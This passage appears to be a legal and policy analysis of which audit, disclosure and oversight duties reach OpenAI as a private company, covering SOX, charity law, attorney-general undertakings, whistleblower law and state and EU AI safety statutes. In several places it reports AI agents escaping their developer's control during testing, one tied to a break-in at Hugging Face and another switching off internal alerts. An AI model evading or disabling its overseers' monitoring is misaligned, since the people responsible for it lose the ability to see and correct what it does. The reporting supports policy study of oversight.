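Google passed the limit in 2003. It filed for its IPO on 29 April 2004, 120 days after the end of the year, and listed that August. In a letter to future shareholders, co-founder Larry Page wrote that the reporting deadline had "accelerated our decision." Google was profitable and did not urgently need the money, but it would soon have had to publish its finances anyway, so staying unlisted had lost one of its main advantages.

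Facebook delayed longer. In 2007 the SEC exempted most employee stock options from the count of holders, and in 2008 its staff let Facebook leave out restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. In January 2011 Goldman Sachs set up a pooled vehicle for its clients to invest in Facebook, but the plan attracted so much attention that the bank restricted it to clients outside the United States. That month Facebook announced that it expected to pass 500 holders during the year anyway and would start publishing financial reports by 30 April 2012.

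The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act became law on 5 April 2012, 25 days before Facebook's deadline. It raised the limit from 500 holders to 2,000, kept a limit of 500 for unaccredited investors, and excluded shares that employees receive as pay from the count. Facebook had already filed for its IPO, and it listed in May.

Under the old test, OpenAI might well have had to register by 2024. It had roughly 770 employees in late 2023 and paid many of them partly in equity. The invented company above would have had 6,360 holders under that test instead of 360.

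After the 2012 change, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of the Semi-Public Company* (2013) predicted that many companies would stay below the new limits while their shareholders looked for other places to trade. It called the only SEC rule then requiring disclosure to buyers in those markets "woefully inadequate." The prediction has held up fairly well. OpenAI's employees have sold about $15 billion of shares in three company-run sales, and the company has still not published an annual report.

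### What OpenAI does not have to do

Most evidence of what OpenAI does voluntarily comes from its own announcements, which cover safety and security better than finance.

| Duty of a listed company | Does OpenAI do it voluntarily? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assess ICFR every year and publish the result | Not publicly | No published assessment |
| Have the chief executive and chief financial officer certify reports | Not publicly | It has no periodic reports to certify |
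| Obtain an auditor's opinion on ICFR | Not publicly | No published opinion |
| Keep an independent audit committee | Unclear | No published account of a committee that meets the SEC's standard |
| Let employees complain confidentially | Yes, in part | It announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024 |
| Describe how the board oversees cybersecurity | In part | It announced an independent safety and security committee in September 2024 |
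| Report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days | Sometimes discloses incidents, but with no deadline | It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 but kept a 2023 breach private |

OpenAI may have adequate financial controls even though it has not published an ICFR assessment. A company preparing for an IPO usually starts documenting its controls well ahead, and large investors can ask for unpublished information. But SpaceX, which was worth more than OpenAI, still had not documented all of its controls days before it listed.

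OpenAI set up the hotline after a law firm reviewed the board's November 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman. Employees and contractors can use it anonymously. OpenAI chose what the hotline covers and who reads the reports, a choice listed companies don't have for accounting complaints. Employees who use the hotline also generally lack SOX's protection from retaliation.

OpenAI's safety and security committee arguably addresses model misuse more directly than anything SEC rules require. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair. The committee can delay the release of a model, and agreements with two state attorneys general have since made parts of this arrangement binding. But while a listed company must publish a yearly description of how the board committee that oversees cybersecurity gets its information, OpenAI does not have to do so for its safety and security committee.

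The 2023 breach shows the main drawback of voluntary disclosure. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. That April, executives told employees and the board about the breach, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024. A listed company might also have kept quiet, since the SEC's four-day rule did not yet exist and the breach may not have been material. Today, a listed company would at least have to decide promptly whether a similar breach was material.

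Federal law prohibits fraud in the sale of any security, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI, so a fund that bought OpenAI stock because of a false statement about its safeguards could sue. OpenAI may also have to give employees financial statements when it pays them in stock, depending on which exemption from registration it uses. Investors and employees get this information privately, while journalists, rivals and researchers can also read a listed company's reports.

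An OpenAI researcher who secretly ran an unreleased model for her brother's business would be about as hard to catch as one at a listed company, because neither employer has to keep a usage log. Being listed would matter more if she falsified accounts to hide the cost, because a listed company's managers must test the controls meant to prevent that, and OpenAI's managers can choose not to.

Other private developers also avoid these duties. Foreign ones such as DeepSeek and Mistral can do so more easily, because Section 12(g) generally does not apply to a foreign company with fewer than 300 holders of record in the United States.

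### What the confidential draft changes

OpenAI's draft registration statement has not triggered any of these duties. The company has submitted the draft, but this does not legally count as filing it. Section 15(d) reporting duties begin only when a filed registration statement takes effect, and Section 12(b) duties begin when the company registers its shares for listing.

SEC staff expect the draft to be substantially complete and to include accounts with a signed auditor's report, so an outside firm has presumably audited OpenAI's finances. That audit includes no opinion on ICFR. OpenAI must also be truthful with SEC staff, because lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime.

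Outsiders cannot read the drafts yet. If OpenAI goes ahead with the IPO, it will have to publish its earlier drafts along with the public filing and disclose the approximate number of its holders of record. If it abandons the plan, the drafts may never become public. In its June statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company said the draft "gives us the option to go public sooner."

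OpenAI can seek confidential review of a draft filing because of an SEC staff policy. The JOBS Act gave that right only to emerging growth companies, and OpenAI's revenue is far too high to qualify. In 2017, SEC staff began accepting confidential drafts from larger companies too. The INVEST Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would write that access into law for all companies, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *House Passes Bipartisan Capital Formation Package* (2026).

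Publicly filing a registration statement would bring OpenAI partly under SOX even before its shares began trading, because the act's definition of an "issuer" includes a company whose filed statement has not yet taken effect. From the filing date, for example, OpenAI could not make new personal loans to its directors or executives, with limited exceptions.

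## What audit and oversight duties reach OpenAI by other routes?

OpenAI files no periodic reports with the SEC, but it still answers to several outsiders. A charity controls it, two state attorneys general oversee that arrangement, large investors can usually demand audited accounts, and federal fraud law covers sales of its shares. Most of this oversight produces financial figures, often in private. A board committee and government investigators could also ask how staff use OpenAI's models, but none of these routes requires OpenAI to keep a usage log.

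| Route | Who receives the information | Could it include internal use of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity audit and federal return | The attorney general, the tax authorities and the public | Hardly ever |
| Undertakings to two attorneys general | A committee of the charity's board and the attorneys general; the public gets a yearly report | Yes, if they ask |
| Government investigations | The investigators; the public if they sue | Yes, if it bears on the case |
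| Investors' and lenders' contracts | The investors and lenders, in confidence | Unlikely |
| Microsoft's SEC filings | The public | No |
| Securities fraud law | The SEC, the courts and investors who sue | Yes, if OpenAI misled investors about it |
| Ban on destroying records | Federal investigators | Yes, if the records exist |
| Whistleblower protection | Whoever the employee tells | Yes, but SOX protects few such reports |

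### Charity law

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business. It owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but it holds charitable assets in California, so California's attorney general supervises it too.

California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004 requires a charity with gross revenue of at least $2 million, excluding some government money, to have an independent accountant audit its annual accounts. The charity must make those accounts available to the attorney general and the public within nine months of year-end. The Foundation announced in March 2026 that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, so it is very likely large enough for the rule to apply.

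A charity of that size must also have an audit committee, which recommends an auditor to the board and reviews the audit. The charity's staff, chief executive and treasurer may not sit on the committee, nor may anyone with a material financial interest in a business that deals with the charity. The committee resembles the one SOX requires of listed companies, but it oversees the charity's accounts. The charity act doesn't require a complaint channel or an auditor's opinion on internal controls.

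The Foundation's accounts may include the company's finances, depending on whether accounting rules require consolidation. Even then, they would show only totals, so the cost of a researcher's evening project would be included in overall computing costs and not reported separately. The same would be true at a listed company.

The Foundation's yearly federal return, Form 990, is also public. It covers income, spending, senior pay and some governance matters, such as whether the charity has a whistleblower policy. A charity must also disclose on the form any "significant diversion" of its assets that it discovered during the year, which includes unauthorized use as well as theft. For a large charity, the threshold is $250,000. If the Foundation discovered that an employee had spent $300,000 worth of its own computing credits on a private project, it would have to report it. It would not have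 to report the researcher in the earlier example, because the $40,000 of computing is below the threshold and, at OpenAI, would belong to the company rather than the Foundation.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025 and agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of commitments. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) sets out California's version. Neither side can end that agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would decide any dispute.

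The undertakings give the most power to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" across the company, and it can require changes, including halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI also promised a contract that would give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information regularly given to its directors.

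On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the reorganization, called this duty the most important concession. The duty could affect internal controls. For example, if the committee wanted a log of everyone who ran an unreleased model, the directors could not cite the cost to shareholders as a reason to refuse.

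The committee's remit covers development, so it seems the committee could ask what the researcher does in the evenings. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and it could argue that writing software for a small business raises neither issue.

The company also promised an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors. This would be the nearest equivalent to a listed company's audit committee, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that the committee existed.

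The attorneys general receive information mainly through meetings. Senior company staff must be available to California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations, which could include internal use of its models if the office put that on the agenda. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those changes, but not to audit how staff use models. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

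The public sees much less. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but it can meet that requirement without describing any internal control. The first report was due around late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it as of September, according to Not For Private Gain.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony weakens earlier criticism of the Foundation's control. Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation would use its powers, and Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company.

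A more serious weakness is that the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. They probably depend on the company for most of what they know. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity by its agents to the tests on 27 June, but advised that the tests did not have to stop. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. If warnings about the agents can fail to reach the board, a report about what one researcher does in the evenings could too.

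The main change since the undertakings is that the Foundation's board has a second director who does not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to make this appointment, and on 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. When those nine oversee the company, they are largely checking decisions they helped to make.

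### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Investigators can demand records that no company would choose to publish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The demands did not depend on whether either company was public or private. Anthropic was weeks from listing, and OpenAI had no listing date.

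California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled customers and the public by claiming to monitor experimental models closely. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

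The claim about monitoring resembles the SEC's claim about SolarWinds' Security Statement, but Bonta does not have to show that anyone misled an investor. He is relying on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to both private and listed companies. If OpenAI told its customers that it logged all internal use of unreleased models but did not, a state could bring a similar case over the researcher's six unrecorded weeks.

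No court has ruled on the allegations, and they concern software agents, not employees. They also suggest that this route can be slow. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, four months after the break-in an office with legal power to demand documents still had little beyond what OpenAI had already chosen to release. Even if OpenAI cooperated fully, it could not produce a usage log that nobody had kept.

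### Investors, lenders and the leaked accounts

Large investors in private companies usually negotiate the right to audited yearly accounts, unaudited quarterly ones, and some access to the company's books. OpenAI's contracts are not public, but investors who put in billions of dollars are unlikely to have accepted less. Typical contracts require investors to keep the information confidential and let the company withhold trade secrets, which would probably include a record of what researchers ask an unreleased model to do.

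OpenAI arranged a $4 billion credit line with a group of banks in October 2024. Banks that lend to a company normally ask for audited accounts and a certificate from a finance executive that the company is meeting the loan's terms. The certificate is a little like the ones SOX requires, but it goes only to the lenders and covers only what they negotiated.

Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect certain corporate records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since the state narrowed the law in 2025, those records have consisted mainly of formal documents such as board minutes and annual accounts. The minutes might cover model misuse, but only if the board discussed it. Directors' duties under Delaware law, including the duty to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company, apply whether or not its stock is listed.

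The public learned what OpenAI's audited accounts contained because someone leaked them. In June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron published figures from the 2025 accounts on his website (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*) and said that the *Financial Times* had independently verified the documents. Later coverage, including Garfinkle (2026), *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, and capefearadvisors, *OpenAI, adding it up*, traces back to that reporting.

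| OpenAI's audited accounts, as reported by Zitron | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |
| Net loss attributed to OpenAI | $5.09 billion | $38.53 billion |

The operating loss is a better guide to the business than the 2025 net loss, which reflects a $41.55 billion accounting charge connected with OpenAI's reorganization, partly offset by losses assigned to other owners.

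The leak is good evidence that OpenAI has an outside audit, but Zitron reported no findings about its internal controls. If the auditor finds a material weakness, professional standards require it to tell management and the board in writing, so OpenAI's directors may know more about its controls than the public does. OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025 were about 480,000 times the value of the researcher's computing, so the auditor would be very unlikely to raise her project.

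At least one OpenAI subsidiary publishes audited accounts. Deloitte's Irish firm audited the 2024 statements of OpenAI Ireland (2025) under Irish company law. The statements cover only that subsidiary's finances.

### What Microsoft publishes about OpenAI

Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI and must report the investment in its accounts. It uses the equity method, which applies when one company has significant influence over another but doesn't control it. Under this method, Microsoft records gains and losses on its investment without adding OpenAI's revenue and costs to its own. OpenAI is also a related party under accounting rules, so Microsoft must disclose its dealings with OpenAI.

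In its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI, $6 billion that OpenAI still owed it, and $11.9 billion paid toward a $13 billion funding commitment. It also recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments, mostly because of the reorganization. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft had another $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of its total. These figures are more reliable than leaked ones because Microsoft's officers certify the reports that contain them.

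Microsoft's assessment of its internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) covers how it records its investment in OpenAI. Its staff need reliable information from OpenAI and must calculate Microsoft's gain or loss correctly. The assessment does not cover OpenAI's controls, and under the auditing standard for ICFR, the auditor's work ordinarily would not either. Microsoft does not run OpenAI, so it cannot order OpenAI's managers to document and test their procedures.

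SEC rules sometimes require a company to file the complete accounts of a business it partly owns, generally if that business reaches 20% of the company's size on certain tests. Microsoft's net gain on OpenAI was about 4% of its pre-tax income, so OpenAI is probably far below that threshold. Even if Microsoft had to file OpenAI's accounts, they would not include an assessment of OpenAI's controls.

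### Fraud in private share sales

The SEC can enforce the ban on securities fraud against private companies too. Its best-known case of this kind is against Theranos, a blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million from investors. In 2018, the SEC charged the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with exaggerating what its technology could do and how much money it made. Theranos had told investors it would generate more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it generated little more than $100,000. Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company, without admitting or denying the charges. In a separate criminal case, a jury later convicted her of defrauding investors.

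Fraud law lets the SEC investigate a private company, but usually after a complaint or scandal. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the SEC subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and began examining his internal messages to find out whether investors had been misled. Officials also asked senior executives to preserve documents. The SEC declined to comment, according to BusinessLIVE's *US SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled* (2024), and it does not appear to have brought charges since.

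More recently, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinize Altman's business dealings before any OpenAI IPO, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. He has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The request does not oblige the SEC to act.

An investigation like the one in 2023 can examine much more of executives' conduct than an ICFR assessment can. If an OpenAI executive used an unreleased model to prepare misleading figures for investors, the SEC could demand the executive's messages and any record of the model's output. The SEC would have much less reason to ask about the researcher's work for her brother unless OpenAI had told investors that such use was impossible.

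### Parts of SOX that bind private companies

Some sections of SOX apply to everyone. Section 802 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun, as long as the person acts in contemplation of one. An OpenAI engineer who deleted usage logs to keep them from the Federal Trade Commission could be prosecuted under this section, just as an engineer at Alphabet could.

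The ban does not require a company to create logs, and it covers routine deletion only if someone intends to obstruct. A company that automatically erases its logs every 30 days for ordinary reasons commits no crime under Section 802. But the deletion could be criminal if an executive shortened that period to three days because investigators were coming.

Section 1107 protects people who give federal law enforcement officers truthful information about any possible federal crime. An employee who told the FBI that a colleague had used a model for hacking would be protected. Anyone who deliberately retaliates against such a person, including by interfering with their job, faces up to ten years in prison. But prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, and the section does not itself give the employee a way to get their job back.

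### Could OpenAI's staff rely on *Lawson v. FMR*?

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that Section 806, SOX's main whistleblower provision, protects employees of reporting companies' private contractors as well as the companies' own staff. The two plaintiffs worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were reporting companies but had no employees, so almost everyone in a position to notice fraud worked for a contractor.

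Section 806 forbids a public company or its contractor from punishing "an employee", and the court held six to three that this covers the contractor's own employees. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that this could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company. The majority considered such cases unlikely and left open how closely an employee's report must relate to the contractor's work for the public company.

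OpenAI is a contractor to reporting companies, including Microsoft, which paid it $303 million in 2025 according to Zitron. Suppose an OpenAI accountant found that managers at the two companies were creating false invoices to inflate Microsoft's revenue. If OpenAI fired her for reporting it, she would have a good argument under *Lawson*, because the fraud would deceive Microsoft's shareholders and she would have discovered it through OpenAI's work for Microsoft.

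Most reports about model misuse would be much harder to bring under the section. A colleague who reported the researcher's evening project would not be reporting fraud on a public company's shareholders. Even a report that OpenAI had overcharged a listed customer might not qualify. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a claim by a contractor's employee who said he had lost his job for reporting that the contractor overbilled Merck, a listed drug company. The judge did not think Congress meant the section to cover a private company's fraud against a public one. Other courts could disagree, but an OpenAI employee would take a considerable risk by relying on *Lawson* alone.

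Microsoft's stake doesn't bring OpenAI under Section 806 either. Since 2010, the section has also covered subsidiaries and affiliates whose finances a reporting company includes in its consolidated accounts, but Microsoft does not consolidate OpenAI.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, including employees of private companies such as OpenAI. The SEC also forbids companies to obstruct such reports. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees give up their right to whistleblower awards.

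California's Labor Code covers many more subjects, and some AI statutes have their own whistleblower rules. The Labor Code protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of any state or federal law. An OpenAI engineer in California who reported a colleague for using a model to break into an ex-partner's email would therefore be protected without having to connect the break-in to shareholders. Protection would be less certain for an employee who reported the researcher's evening project, because breaking company policy is not always illegal.

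## Which AI safety laws require internal controls whether or not a developer is listed?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have AI safety laws that require frontier AI developers to have internal controls, and the main duties are the same for listed and private companies. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028. The EU's rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, and its regulator has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

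All of these laws apply as fully to OpenAI as to Alphabet, and all address internal use in some way. But they focus on catastrophes, so most of their requirements don't cover an employee's ordinary misuse of a model, and none requires a developer to keep a general usage log.

| Law | Usage log? | Reports to the board? | Independent audit? | Can a regulator see the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
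| California SB 53 | No | Only employees' safety complaints, every quarter | No | Partly: risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Partly: the same, and the regulator can add reporting rules |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | Only employees' safety complaints, every quarter | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Partly: the same as California, plus a redacted audit report |
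| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, they set rules for auditors | The state will keep a register of auditors |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | No | Yes, for companies that follow the Code | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Yes, it can demand documents and test models |

### How the laws choose companies

The three state safety laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about 26 times that amount. SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total because affiliates include parent companies.

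Large developers have the full set of duties. A startup that trained a frontier model but earned only $50 million would have to publish basic facts about each model it released and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

The EU's threshold is lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

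Listing does matter in one minor provision. New York and Illinois require each large developer to file a statement about its ownership. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the previous five years, while a listed one must name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI will therefore have to name Microsoft, which owns about 25% of it. The difference makes sense because federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to identify themselves publicly.

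### California's SB 53

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. Four of them concern internal controls:

- governance practices that ensure the company does what the framework promises
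- security practices that stop "internal or external parties" from altering or moving unreleased model weights without permission
- a review of risk assessments before the company releases a model or uses it extensively internally
- the assessment and management of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The developer decides what to write about each subject, but it can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. If it had promised there to log all internal use of unreleased models, the researcher's six weeks of unrecorded use would point to a violation. Not keeping logs would break no rule if the framework didn't mention them. The developer could also delete the promise, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

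The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the framework must cover. A risk counts only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight."

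That last condition excludes many insiders. If an engineer personally directed an unreleased model through an attack on a power grid, the model would be under human oversight throughout, so the attack would not fit the third category however much damage it did. The weapons category, however, clearly covers people who misuse a model. Using a model to trade on secrets or read a competitor's email would fall far below the harm threshold in any case.

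Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. State officials therefore learn what the company concluded but do not automatically receive the evidence behind it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late changes to the bill removed the assessments from its public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

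### Incidents and whistleblowers in California

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The late changes also narrowed this duty, so the theft of model weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a model's weights to a rival, the developer might therefore not have to report it under SB 53, although a listed developer might have to disclose the theft to investors under Item 1.05.

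The definition covers misbehaving models better. It includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents might well have met this definition when they switched off internal alerts around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. The public may never learn whether OpenAI reported this under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

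SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the act. The developer must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

This resembles the complaint channel that SOX requires, with two differences. SOX complaints go to independent directors, while these also go to senior managers. The new channel is also guaranteed only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A colleague who sat next to the researcher and noticed her evening project would probably not qualify. The late changes also removed contractors from the act's whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly's list of the amendments.

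If the company punishes a protected employee, the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million originally. OpenAI took in $1 million about every 40 minutes in 2025, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The prospect of an attorney general publicly accusing a company of breaking its own safety promises is probably a stronger deterrent, especially for a company that hopes to go public.

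### New York's RAISE Act

As introduced, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to hire third-party auditors, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, objected that the bill left third-party assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion.

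Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She considered its obligations too broad and not specific enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They replaced much of the text with language from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendments did not restore the audit.

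The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, therefore requires the same kind of framework as SB 53 and the same summaries of risk from internal use. The criticism about outside assessment still applies, because a developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties. The act also has no whistleblower section.

In other respects, New York is stricter than California. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. The developer can propose its own schedule for the summaries, but the regulator must agree. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

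The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and it can write rules that add reporting requirements. This power may turn out to be the most important difference, because the office could ask developers for more detail about how they control internal use without waiting for the legislature. Its authority to make them create usage logs is less certain, because the act mentions reporting and publication but not recordkeeping.

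### Illinois and the first required audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), although only one of them has since listed.

The act copies most of SB 53 but uses New York's deadline for incident reports and its higher fines. Its main addition is an annual audit requirement, which applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the section covering the framework, the public reports on new models and the summaries of risk from internal use.

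The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows several ideas from financial auditing. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result of the audit. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. A named lead auditor signs the report.

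That report must include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry them out. Of these US statutes, this one comes closest to an ICFR audit for AI safety. If a developer's framework promised to monitor internal use, an auditor would want evidence of the monitoring, most obviously a usage log. An auditor who sampled that log might even come across the researcher's evening sessions. But the act doesn't define internal controls, and an auditor could reasonably examine only those that deal with catastrophic risk.

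Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Investors in a listed company, by contrast, can read an auditor's full opinion on ICFR but learn little from it about how the auditor reached it.

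If the SEC adopts its proposal, which would delay SpaceX's and Anthropic's first auditor attestations, an outside auditor could be assessing both companies' safety controls under the Illinois law years before one has to give an opinion on their financial controls.

Developers have time to prepare, and the law firm Skadden's Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest holding a trial audit first. (Their summary also lists a $100 million training-cost test for New York, which the amended act no longer contains.)

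### Who will audit the auditors?

In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms. The comparison fits their purpose, but accounting firms have detailed standards, and the PCAOB inspects their work. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and nobody has yet settled what those are for an AI safety framework. Two auditors could therefore examine the same controls and reach different but defensible conclusions.

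California has started to fill this gap. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on unregistered people may not conduct a "covered AI audit". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), that term means an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

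California's two new AI laws seem to regulate auditors rather than require developers to have audits. Some headlines, such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggest that audits are now mandatory, but StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes verification organizations that "can assess" AI systems. A developer in California would therefore bring in an auditor only if another law required it or the developer chose to.

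OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still being developed. Its concern has some basis, since a developer could face different auditing standards in California and Illinois. But Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028 even if better standards aren't ready by then.

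### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Developers have one way to show they comply in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the act and may have to convince the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

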